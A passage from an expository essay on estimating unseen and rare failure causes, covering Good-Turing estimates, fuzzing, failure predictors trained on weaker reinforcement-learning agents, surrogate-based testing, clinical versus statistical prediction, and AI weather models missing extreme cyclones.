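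An estimate from 30 failures is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate at about 0.61/n, which for n = 30 means a typical error of up to 14 percentage points. The true share behind the company's 30% estimate could easily be 16% or 44%. Relative errors can be much larger when the unseen share is small. If no type had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, which is not credible. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can achieve a vanishing relative error for every possible distribution of types, so some assumption about the distribution is necessary.

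Even so, a rough figure could help designers. The students and mechanics who judged pruned fault trees had only their own sense of what was missing, and they gave far too little weight to the "all other problems" branch. If a company bases its tree mainly on past failures, it can use the Good-Turing estimate to get a figure for that branch that doesn't depend on its designers' sense of what is missing.

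### When the counts mislead

Good-Turing and the rule of three both assume that observations are independent and that conditions stay the same, but neither assumption fits a delivery robot very well.

Failures tend to come in clusters. Suppose five of the nine causes seen once had each stopped two robots instead of one, for example because a second robot followed the first into the same puddle. The record would then hold 35 failures with only four causes seen once, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 11%. The record would look much more complete, even though the company would know no more about its causes than before.

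Software updates and changing surroundings can also break the assumption of a constant failure rate, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, though they still consider the standard models a useful approximation. For the robot, an update might remove three recorded causes and add one that no earlier trip could have revealed. Winter, a new city or a new rule for remote operators could also change the causes. The 5,000 old trips would then come from a somewhat different system, and no formula applied to them could correct for that.

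The 30% estimate also depends on engineers' judgement about which failures share a cause and so count as one type. If they describe every rescue in full detail, all 30 are unique and the estimate is 100%, but if they file every rescue under "robot got stuck", it is zero.

### Testing software as a search for species

Types are easier to assign in software testing, because a program can do it automatically. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to ecological surveys, in which biologists catch a sample of insects and estimate how many species they have missed. Each insect corresponds to a test input from a fuzzer, a tool that generates and runs huge numbers of inputs. Each species corresponds to a path through the program's code, and a path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species.

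In his main example, the fuzzer ran on a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was 7 in a million. After a day, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the estimate had fallen to 8 in ten million. No input had crashed the library. A first crash would have to take a new path, so these estimates are also upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends using them this way when test runs expose no errors.

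The Good-Turing bounds are loose, however, as bounds on crashes alone. After the first 12 hours, the rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 63.6 million, about 150 times smaller. But Good-Turing also measures how much of the program's behaviour the tests have not yet reached, which cannot be inferred from a count of zero crashes.

Böhme also estimated the total number of species, using a formula that the ecological statistician Chao designed as a lower bound. It adds roughly f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The robot's record contains 14 causes, nine seen once and three seen twice, so the formula gives a total of about 27. The company should expect at least 13 more causes.

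To test the formula, Böhme ran the fuzzer on six programs, ten times each, and compared early estimates with those from the same runs after 100 hours. The estimates came within 10% of the 100-hour estimates in under 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. Because this compares the method with its own later output, it tests whether the estimates are stable more than whether they are accurate. Böhme also continued the runs for one of the two 48-hour programs to 800 hours, which gives a harder test. The estimates at 48 hours had implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but the longer runs found 10,846 on average.

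His fuzzer also broke the assumption of unchanged conditions, because it kept any input that had reached a new path and tried variations on it. This simple guided search changed the probabilities of reaching the remaining paths as it ran. One run on the image library seemed to have levelled off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after some 65 hours. A search that looks nearly finished can jump like this when the fuzzer happens to produce a "magic number", a particular value that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it.

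### Thousands of faults that hardly ever fail

The examples so far have had a dozen or two causes, but some systems seem to have thousands. Edward Adams of IBM studied how often individual faults in the company's large software systems made them fail. According to Zhao and colleagues, he found that more than 60% were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Adams's 1984 paper covered problems that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. Ladkin (2005) reads it as saying that one third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. The figures may differ because one is a share of faults and the other a share of reports, and a fault that often causes failures can generate more reports.

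Adams could estimate such low rates because he knew how much customers had used their machines. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls Adams's paper one of the few with usage data, which existed because IBM charged by machine usage. Most collections of software faults list failures without recording how long the software had run.

On either reading, faults that are individually negligible may not be negligible together. One copy of a program with 5,000 faults of this kind would fail about once a year. A thousand copies would fail about 1,000 times a year, and most of those failures would involve a fault that had not caused a failure before. By the absence formula, 82% of the faults would still be unseen after all thousand copies had run for a year.

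A designer who anticipates causes one at a time makes slow progress, because removing one of the 5,000 faults lowers the failure rate by only 0.02%. A model fitted to the year's failures can learn from about 900 faults, and it can help with the other 4,100 only if they share something with those 900. But Adams measured how often software failed, not how much harm the failures did. If only a few of the rare faults can injure somebody, finding those few may still be very valuable.

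### Driving more miles or choosing the scenarios

If a record is too short, the company can run more trips or spend the same effort on test scenarios that people have chosen. Zhao and colleagues use a mathematical model adapted from software testing to compare these two options for automated vehicles. They treat driving more miles as random testing, since the vehicle meets situations in roughly the same proportions as in normal use.

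In the simplest version, a vehicle has one failure cause, which strikes in a fraction q of situations. If a test triggers the failure, engineers repair it completely and introduce no new fault. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

q(1 − q)^t,

which is just q multiplied by the chance that the cause stayed absent. For chosen scenarios, testers divide all situations into n types and run tᵢ tests of type i, each of which has a probability dᵢ of revealing the failure. The expected failure probability is then

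q(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

If the cause can produce failures in every type of scenario, as a general weakness in the vehicle's perception might, chosen scenarios are better at finding it only if they reveal it more often per test than ordinary driving does. If the cause is confined to one type, the better method depends on how common that type is in normal use. Chosen scenarios work better when the type is rare, because testers include it more often than it occurs on the road, but random testing works better when the type is common, because most of the chosen tests are then spent on other types. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

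As an example of the second case, suppose that the robot passes a wet glass shelter on one trip in 1,000 and hits it one time in ten, so q is one in 10,000. The company can run 5,000 tests, and its engineers divide them equally among 20 types of scenario, 250 to each.

| How the tests treat wet shelters | Chance that no test reveals the failure |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random trips | 61% |
| Wet shelters are one of the 20 types | less than one in a billion |
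| They fall within a broad type, "driving along a pavement", that makes up half of all trips | 95% |
| No type includes them | 100% |

The failure cause and the number of tests are the same in every row. Designers do far better than random testing if they list wet shelters as a separate case, and worse if they don't. To list them, designers only have to suspect that wet shelters deserve separate treatment, without knowing that the robot will hit the glass or why.

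The model doesn't estimate how often designers draw the right line, and Zhao and colleagues tested no vehicles. They warn that finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle safer, since clever scenarios might find only 5,000-year bugs while random driving finds a few that matter more. This objection is fair if all failures are equally bad, but it is weaker for rare and severe causes, because the tester can count only serious crashes as failures and apply the same formulas to them.

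Testers usually run chosen scenarios in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues propose a way to certify that the failure rate in a simulator is nearly the same as on the road, but they acknowledge that the rates can match even when the failures are very different.

### What a model can learn about an unseen cause

The absence formula treats every cause as unrelated to the others, which makes it seem to support the defenders' second premise, that a fitted model cannot represent what is absent from its data. Suppose that five of the robot's twenty one-in-10,000 causes involve transparent surfaces, such as shelters, shop doors and glass railings. Each has a 61% chance of being absent from 5,000 trips, but the chance that all five are absent is only 8%. A model that can recognise what the five have in common will probably have at least one example to work from, and on average two or three.

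So the premise is not true in general. Rabiee and colleagues' predictor achieved this kind of transfer in an unfamiliar simulated city. Böhme's fuzzer benefited similarly, because variations on a successful input made "neighbouring" paths easier to reach.

Two or three examples give a model little to learn from, though. A model trained on two late stops at shop doors could learn that glass is dangerous, that doors are dangerous, or that the robot brakes late on that street. Only the first lesson helps at a glass bus shelter. An engineer who knows how depth sensors work can choose between these explanations without another failure, while the model needs more data or a restriction that someone builds in.

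The premise holds for causes that resemble nothing in the record. Böhme compares them to species that live only on Madagascar, which a survey of the world's other rainforests will miss however many insects it collects. The sampling method can also have a built-in limit. Most fuzzers never vary the operating system or the date, so they cannot find a fault that depends on either. A robot simulator in which the electronics always work has the same kind of limit, so a million simulated railway crossings would not include one where the robot loses power and stalls on the tracks. Borrowing failures from weaker versions of the robot, or extrapolating from its danger scores, would help only if the weaker versions had stalled or the scores reflected the state of the electronics. Otherwise the idea that the robot could lose power on a crossing has to come from outside the record, perhaps from an engineer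 who has seen a circuit board fail in another machine.

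## Learning where a system fails from its weaker versions

When a short record contains no failures, a failure predictor has nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions of the same system, which they called a continuation approach.

This approach was tested on two kinds of agent, control software that had learned by trial and error in a simulator. One drove a racing car and the other kept a humanoid body upright. The typical finished humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 training runs. Fitting a predictor to the finished agent's own failures would have taken far more runs than training the agent did.

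### From training failures to new tests

The method has five steps:

1. During training, the engineers record the starting condition x of every run and whether the run failed. They also record how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.
2. They discard the earliest runs, when the agent failed at almost everything. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 150,000 runs for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.
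3. They fit a neural network, f(x), that estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the noise.
4. They draw a batch of new starting conditions at random from the input distribution and calculate f for each, which costs almost nothing.
5. They run the finished agent on the condition with the highest f. If it doesn't fail, they draw a new batch and repeat.

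For driving, x was a list of 12 numbers describing the shape of the track, and each batch contained 1,000 tracks. For the humanoid, x was a standing pose, and each batch contained 10,000 poses.

Drawing a fresh batch of conditions each time makes the tests more varied than running only the condition with the highest f of all. That condition is also hard to find, and the predictor may be wrong about it. Batch size affects the results less than one might expect. With batches a tenth of the size, the search needed about five times as many runs to find a failure, which was still far fewer than random testing needed.

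### Five runs instead of a thousand

Uesato and colleagues evaluated five separately trained agents of each kind and worked out how many runs each method needed, on average, to find a first failure. The table shows the median agent's result, with the range across all five in parentheses.

| Agent | Random testing | Rerunning training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | found none | 5 (3 to 11) |
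| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Random testing typically needed 198 times as many runs as the predictor to find a failure in driving, and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid. The predictor's advantage in time was smaller because fitting it takes time. Random testing took 2.7 hours to find a driving failure, while the predictor took about five minutes to fit and 1.1 minutes to find one, making it 27 times as fast overall. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours, while the predictor took 70 minutes to fit and six minutes to find a failure, making it 61 times as fast. Fitting time would matter less on physical robots, where each run would take much longer than in a simulator.

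These figures exclude the training runs, which the engineers needed anyway. A company that buys a finished robot may not have the training logs, and the record of 5,000 delivery trips with 20 rescues would be a poor substitute for 200,000 training runs. The method can make up for the shortage of failures in the finished system only when plenty of data is available on its predecessors.

### Why rerunning old failures can find nothing

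A simpler way to use the training record is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures, beginning with the most recent. Uesato and colleagues called this prioritised replay. It needs no model, and it usually beat random testing on the humanoid by a factor of about ten. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, which could still fall from other poses, so the researchers had to use random testing for that agent.

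The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the tracks they had failed on were in the test range, and the finished agents handled all of them.

An agent can learn to handle the situations it failed in and still have the underlying weakness. If the delivery robot braked late at two shop doors and its software has since improved, it may now stop at both doors and still hit a third. A company that turns each past incident into a test can therefore pass all its tests while the weakness remains. The predictor avoids this problem because it can rate doors the robot has never visited.

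### Correcting the failure rate

Guided search deliberately runs too many dangerous situations, so the share of tests that fail greatly exaggerates the failure rate in normal use. Importance weights correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the tests. If cᵢ is 1 when test i fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over n tests is

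P̂ = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

On average, each situation contributes q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · P(fail | x) to the estimate. The q(x) terms cancel, leaving p(x) · P(fail | x), which is the situation's true contribution to the failure rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

The robot in the earlier example passes a wet glass shelter on one trip in 1,000 and hits it one time in ten, so it fails on one trip in 10,000. If the predictor directs half of 1,000 tests to wet shelters, about 50 tests end in a collision. Wet shelters are 500 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each collision counts as 1/500 of a failure. The weighted total is 0.1 failures in 1,000 trips, or one in 10,000.

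Uesato and colleagues chose tests by drawing situations at random and accepting each with probability √f(x). They proved that this rule gives the most stable estimate if the predictor is exactly right. If the predictor is wrong, the estimate is still correct on average but can be useless in practice. For example, a second kind of trip might also occur once in 10,000 and always end in failure, but the predictor might rate it so safe that it appears in tests a hundredth as often as in normal use. The company will run only one evaluation, and in 999 out of 1,000 evaluations of this size, the trip will not appear and the estimate will leave it out. In the remaining one, it will appear once with a weight of 100 and add ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate, which makes the average over all 1,000 correct.

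In the driving experiments, testing with the predictor took 750 runs to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing took 11,000. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000 for random testing. These gains, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than the gains in finding a first failure, because estimating the rate requires samples of every common kind of failure, not just one.

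Uesato and colleagues took the results as evidence that the predictor covered all the ways the agents could fail, since missing one would have made the estimates very unstable. That seems right for common causes of failure. But an estimate that omits the cause of a tenth of all failures can still be within a factor of three of the true value, so the test could not show that the predictor covered the rarest causes.

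### When the versions fail in different ways

The continuation approach assumes that weak and finished versions fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues explain the assumption with an idealised case in which the true probability of failure splits into two factors:

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ).

Here g(x) measures how difficult situation x is, and h(θ) measures how weak version θ of the agent is. If an early version fails r times as often as the finished one, it supplies r times as many examples of failure, so a model can learn g about r times as fast. The model may estimate h badly for the finished version, which so rarely fails. This doesn't harm the search, because h multiplies every situation's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

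The assumption fails when improvements change which situations are difficult. Suppose early versions of the delivery robot drove slowly. They tipped over at one in five high kerbs but always stopped before hitting glass. Engineers then fixed the tipping and raised the robot's speed, and it started hitting one in ten wet shelters.

| Situation | Share of trips | Early versions fail | Finished version fails |
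|---|---|---|---|
| High kerb | 1 in 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Wet glass shelter | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 10% |

No single g(x) fits both versions. A predictor trained on the early ones will rank kerbs above shelters. A batch of 1,000 random trips will contain about 50 with a high kerb, so the search would keep choosing those and never find the collision, while random testing would find it after about 10,000 trips on average. If the predictor also took the stage of training as an input, it might learn that kerbs became safer, but it couldn't learn that glass became dangerous, because no recorded version had ever hit glass.

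Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor, so that the search needs at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. With the kerb-trained predictor, this combined search would find the glass at the speed of random testing. The approach worked well on both of the researchers' agents. It probably helped that each agent's body or car and its task stayed the same throughout training.

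Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, independently tested the same kind of predictor, with less reassuring results. Its performance varied widely with the course of training. They attributed this to agents not improving steadily. An agent may get worse for a while, and its failures during that time may have little in common with those of the finished version. Uesato and colleagues had also noticed that reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version of a humanoid agent was not always the safest.

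Vardhan and Sztipanovits added a generative model, a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the recorded failures. It generates new situations similar to those that failed before, instead of rating randomly drawn ones. They tested it on a simulated car that had to brake for an obstacle. In one scenario only the car's initial speed varied, and in the other the road also had a patch with different friction.

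Random testing needed an average of 10,738 runs to find a failure in the first scenario and 22,252 in the second, while the predictor needed 6 and 36. Alternating between the predictor and the generative model needed 3 and 5, over a thousand times fewer than random testing. Used alone, the generative model needed 4 runs in the second scenario but 3,991 in the first. Vardhan and Sztipanovits say that it does worse when the recorded failures lie far from the real ones, as one would expect of a method that imitates past failures.

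They present expert knowledge as one source the generative model can learn from, and criticise the earlier predictor for being unable to use it. However, they gave the generative model no expert data in these experiments, so the thousandfold gain came from training records alone. Their claim that expert data would improve the search further is plausible but untested.

### Faster than random testing, but perhaps not than people

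Neither study compared the predictor with human-designed test scenarios. Random testing is a weak baseline when failures are rare, and an engineer with only a few tests to run would not choose them at random.

The braking car shows how much this could matter. In the test that varied only the car's initial speed, that speed followed a bell curve with a mean of 38 miles an hour and a standard deviation of 11. A failure once in 10,738 runs is about as rare as a speed above 79 miles an hour. If the failures were the runs with the highest initial speeds, an engineer would have found one almost immediately by testing the car at high speed.

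People had already identified sharp turns as a likely cause of the racing car's failures. Uesato and colleagues gave the agents extra-sharp turns in training because this cut the failure rate about twentyfold. A tester with the same suspicion might have picked the test tracks with the sharpest bends and found a failure in far fewer than 1,000 runs. Nobody measured this, so it is unclear how much smaller the 198-fold gain would be against a competent human tester.

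People also chose the range of situations to search. The racing car drove alone, on tracks that differed only in shape. The humanoid's starting poses came from runs of another trained agent, and the researchers left out every run that ended in a fall, to make sure that standing was possible. The search therefore did not cover traffic or slippery floors. In the same way, a robot company that searched only dry streets would not cover wet shelters.

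Later tools still depend on such choices. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for failures of a simulated self-driving car. The search learns which scenario settings tend to cause a crash and which details of the simulation, such as shadows or camera noise, it can simplify without changing the outcome. It found failures up to 18 times as fast as methods that always used the most detailed simulation. People had selected the ten types of scenario from a classification of earlier crashes involving autonomous vehicles, so the search could find new combinations of speed and distance that led to a known type of crash, but not a new type of crash.

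### Failures that have gone out of date

Researchers now usually call this kind of predictor a surrogate, meaning a fast model that stands in for a slow test. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced Indago, a tool that also learns from training failures. Indago changes a situation step by step to raise its predicted probability of failure, rather than picking the worst of many random situations. It found 50% more failures than earlier techniques. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends Indago to also seek tests that differ from one another, so that the search finds a wider range of failures.

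These comparisons set one automated method against another. The older ones also treated the outcomes in the training log as true of the finished agent, a flaw that bears on the central assumption. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked this for an agent that parks a car. Its log contained 5,099 runs, including 132 failures. They reran 4,547 of the recorded situations with the finished agent, and 91 outcomes changed. The agent succeeded in 71 cases logged as failures and failed in 20 logged as successes.

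Only 2% of outcomes changed, but failures were rare to begin with, and more than half of the recorded ones had disappeared. The finished agent failed in about 1.4% of the situations, or roughly 65 of them, and 20 of these failures, about three in ten, were new. Some of the new failures may have come from chance, since training adds noise to an agent's actions and two runs from the same start can end differently. Even so, the results suggest that weaker versions are an informative but incomplete guide to the finished one.

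Xu and colleagues also pointed out that a search which starts from recorded failures can score well by finding the same failures again, so they counted only new ones. Their surrogate is a world model, which learns from the log how a run unfolds from one moment to the next. Given a new situation, it generates several imagined runs and estimates how likely they are to end in failure. Every moment of a successful run helps train it, whereas Indago's predictor learns only whether each run failed. This should be an advantage when a log contains 5,000 runs and 132 failures.

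With the same number of simulator runs, the best search using the world model found 29% more new failures than the strongest competing method for parking, 22% more for a humanoid and 79% more for a small self-driving car. It also ranked failures more accurately in situations outside the training range, such as parking spaces the agent had never used and roads with more bends. But people had built these situations by extending features that the model already measured, so they resemble the bus shelter, which shares its glass with a shop door, more than the robot whose electronics fail on a railway line.

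### When the real system allows few tests

A surrogate may also come from a different system. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents IRTest, which starts with a predictor fitted to another agent's failures and corrects it using test results from the target agent. Most of its tests are situations the predictor marks as dangerous, and the rest are chosen at random.

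IRTest makes the correction in two ways. With plenty of tests, it retrains the whole neural network on the results. With fewer, it keeps several ready-made predictors and adjusts only the few numbers that set how much weight each one gets. The researchers compared both methods after 10,000 tests on three simulated tasks. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a predictor ranks failing situations above safe ones.

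| Task | Best predictor from other agents | Predictor from the tested agent | Retrained network | Weighted predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hunters catch a target | 0.081 | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.146 |
| Three agents reach landmarks without colliding | 0.306 | 0.668 | 0.213 | 0.541 |
| A two-legged walker crosses rough ground | 0.182 | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.223 |

Adjusting a few weights clearly worked better than retraining a network when tests were limited. But one of the three predictors had already been trained on a large set of earlier results from the agent under test. The experiment therefore shows that IRTest can identify a good predictor when it already has one, which is easier than adapting to an unfamiliar system. Counting 10,000 tests as limited data is also generous, since that is twice the delivery company's entire record.

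The retrained version is more worrying for anyone looking for rare causes, because it found failures more efficiently by concentrating on a narrower set of them. In the hunting task, with 5% of the tests chosen at random, the share of the predictor's danger warnings that were correct rose from 6% to 32% over 150,000 tests, but the share of all failing situations it flagged fell from 56% to 14%. When half of the tests were random, it still flagged 42% of failing situations by the end, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. Random tests will eventually reach every possible failure, but a company with a few thousand tests cannot wait that long. All the versions of IRTest found failures at a higher rate than random testing, which was again the baseline.

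Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, work with much smaller numbers, between 30 and 170 tests of the target system. They supplement these with results from a cheaper proxy, such as a simulator or a related system. For a group of similar situations, their estimate of the risk is

risk ≈ m + β · (s₁ − s₀),

where m is the average prediction of a model fitted to the target tests, s₀ is the proxy's average score in the same situations, and s₁ is its average score in additional ones. The factor β grows with the correlation between proxy and target. If the two are unrelated, β falls towards zero and the method ignores the proxy.

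The results depended heavily on that correlation. In a task that used recorded driving scenes, the correlation was only about 0.15 where failures occurred, and the proxy helped little. In a test of image recognition on real streets, with computer-generated copies of those streets as the proxy, the correlation was about 0.5, and the proxy raised the share of failures that the model recognised from 18% to 49%. A rival method assumed that every proxy failure would also happen on the target, and it missed failures that occurred only on the target.

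Parashar and colleagues also reward tests that differ from earlier ones, which seems to have helped find severe failures. In the street task, removing the reward raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 24% to at least 30%, but lowered the share that revealed a more severe one from 3% to 2% or less. The differences in severe failures are too small to be strong evidence. In 30 tests of a four-legged robot, about 20% of the method's tests revealed a severe failure, compared with none for a rival search. That comparison rests on two repetitions, and "severe" meant that the robot strayed far from its commanded speed, which doesn't necessarily hurt anyone. Across the tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other automated searches. This is far less than a thousandfold improvement, but Parashar and colleagues had no long record of the target's own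 training failures to draw on.

A surrogate can do most harm when testers use it to decide which tests to skip. *SimFusion* (2026) describes an existing method that puts an error margin around each prediction. If the whole margin lies on the safe side, the tester accepts the prediction and skips the full simulation. The margin comes from the surrogate's average error on a set of validation cases, so it will be too narrow for a situation unlike any of them. Such situations arise in drone testing, where *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reports that its surrogate's predictions did not transfer well between missions with different kinds of flight path.

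Uesato and colleagues' humanoid predictor compared each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the record and gave unfamiliar poses, those very different from even their closest matches, a higher probability of failure. For the delivery robot, a similar rule would move a strange new shelter to the front of the testing queue, but only if the predictor's inputs included whatever made the shelter strange.

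## Knowledge of causes compared with patterns in past cases

A predictor trained on weaker versions of a system still depends on recorded failures. Defenders of human designers argue that engineers can go beyond the record by reasoning from how a system works. Psychologists have tested a related claim about expert judgement since the 1950s. More recently, weather researchers have run controlled tests of how learned models behave when a whole class of events is missing from their data.

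### The man with the broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula fitted to past cases converts recorded facts about the person into a forecast. Some psychologists objected to formulas on principle. Gordon Allport had argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so, because he may differ from the others in ways that matter.

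This objection is right in Meehl's best-known example. A formula gives a man a 90% chance of making his weekly visit to the cinema, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should ignore the formula and predict that he will stay at home.

Meehl returned to the example in *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957), where he imagined a formula based on 750 past cases, none involving a broken leg. By the rule of three, such a record shows only that broken legs affect fewer than about one case in 250. The observer may never have known a cinema-goer with a broken leg either, but she knows that a broken leg stops people moving about and that they have to move about to get to the cinema. She can therefore predict that someone with a broken leg won't go.

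Her reasoning still relies on past cases, though they come from a much wider record than the formula's. A formula that included "can he walk?" among its inputs might have given the same answer. She also made her prediction after hearing about the injury, so she didn't anticipate it. People who write test scenarios have a harder task because they must think of events like the broken leg before they happen.

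### Too many broken legs

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl himself argued that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose the formula is right about 900 of 1,000 cinema visits. An observer who overrules it for five broken legs, and is right each time, raises the total to 905. If she also overrules it in 100 cases because the man looks tired or the film has bad reviews, and is right in 30 of them, she gains 30 correct predictions and loses 70. The total falls to 865. In general, overruling a yes-or-no formula k times and being right in a share c of those cases changes the number of correct predictions by

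k(2c − 1),

so it helps only if the expert is right more than half the time.

Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain disease from test results. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians using the same results classified 58% correctly, and 75% when they also had the formula's answer, so they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula.

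Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The experts' experience made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though an expert is likely to learn about unusual but decisive facts, such as a broken leg, in an interview.

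Overruling a model sometimes improves its forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies whose staff could adjust a computer's figures, and compared the original and adjusted forecasts with what happened. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, probably because staff were too optimistic. Large adjustments may have helped more than small ones because people make large changes when they have learned something specific, like the loss of a big customer, and small ones on a vague feeling.

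### Why average accuracy says little about rare cases

Grove and colleagues' result is good evidence against trusting expert hunches in ordinary cases, but weak evidence about rare exceptions such as broken legs. If five cases in 1,000 involve a broken leg, handling them all perfectly raises overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point, far too little to offset the formula's usual advantage. A study of 100 cases would have a 61% chance of including none. The averages would therefore look much the same whether experts were excellent or hopeless at recognising rare exceptions.

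Mistaken exceptions also do less harm in testing than in diagnosis. A clinician who wrongly overrules a formula gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, while an engineer who wrongly suspects a hazard wastes a test. Suppose the robot company's engineers list 100 suspicions and only three turn out to be real. These would be very poor predictions, but 100 tests that reveal three serious causes would be well worth running if random trips revealed one failure in 10,000. Too many exceptions become a serious problem when each test is expensive, or when weak suspicions crowd out strong ones.

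The studies of clinical prediction do not settle whether human-designed scenarios or learned models better anticipate rare, severe failures. Few of the cases were rare enough to test this, and the experts were judging people rather than machines whose workings they understood.

### Deleting the strongest storms

Researchers can rarely test how a model handles an event absent from its data, because they usually learn about such events too late. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately left events out of a model's training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction to make the next. They trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, from 1979 to 2015.

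The researchers measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets:

- the full data;
- the data without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the top three classes of strength;
- the data with a quarter removed at random, but with all those strong cyclones kept;
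- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set, each starting from different random values, and tested them on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The randomly thinned set controlled for having less data.

Networks trained on the full or randomly thinned data forecast these storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong cyclones failed. When their forecast started from a storm that was still weak, the storm strengthened for about a day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in the training data, the networks predicted that it would weaken.

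In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks whose training included strong cyclones reached Category 5. The networks trained without such cyclones gave a misleading forecast of a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated that it was unreliable.

A forecasting service could not have detected this from the usual measures of accuracy either. All three kinds of network were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest storms.

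### Storms from another ocean

Networks trained without the western Pacific's strong cyclones did much better on storms there than networks trained without any strong cyclones. The former predicted that all 13 tested storms would strengthen, and for three of them did about as well as networks trained on the full data. These networks had lost about half of the strong-cyclone data. Networks trained without North Atlantic storms also applied some of what they had learned elsewhere to that region.

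The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained storms from higher latitudes with pressures just as low, but these didn't help the network predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy mainly from heat released as water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes depend on temperature contrasts in the atmosphere. Sun and colleagues conclude that a network can apply what it learned in one place to another when the storms develop in similar ways, but that similar pressure alone is not enough.

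For the delivery robot, transferring between oceans is like learning about glass shelters in one city and applying that knowledge in another. Extrapolating from weak to strong cyclones is like learning about a crash from near-failures, which tail forecasts also try to do. The cyclone result is a reason for caution about learning from near-failures, though some failures may change more smoothly than cyclones do as they get worse.

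Sun and colleagues also checked whether the networks reproduced a basic balance of forces in a cyclone:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V.

The left side represents the inward force from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, and r is the distance from the storm's centre. The right side represents the effects of the circling wind, whose speed is V, and of the Earth's rotation, which enters through f. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Forecasts from networks trained on the full data did not satisfy it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and were no more consistent with it than forecasts from networks trained without strong cyclones.

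The networks trained on the full data could therefore forecast strong storms without reproducing one of the main laws that govern them. This suggests that they did better because they had examples of such storms. Sun and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and doubt that forcing the networks to obey the balance would make up for missing examples.

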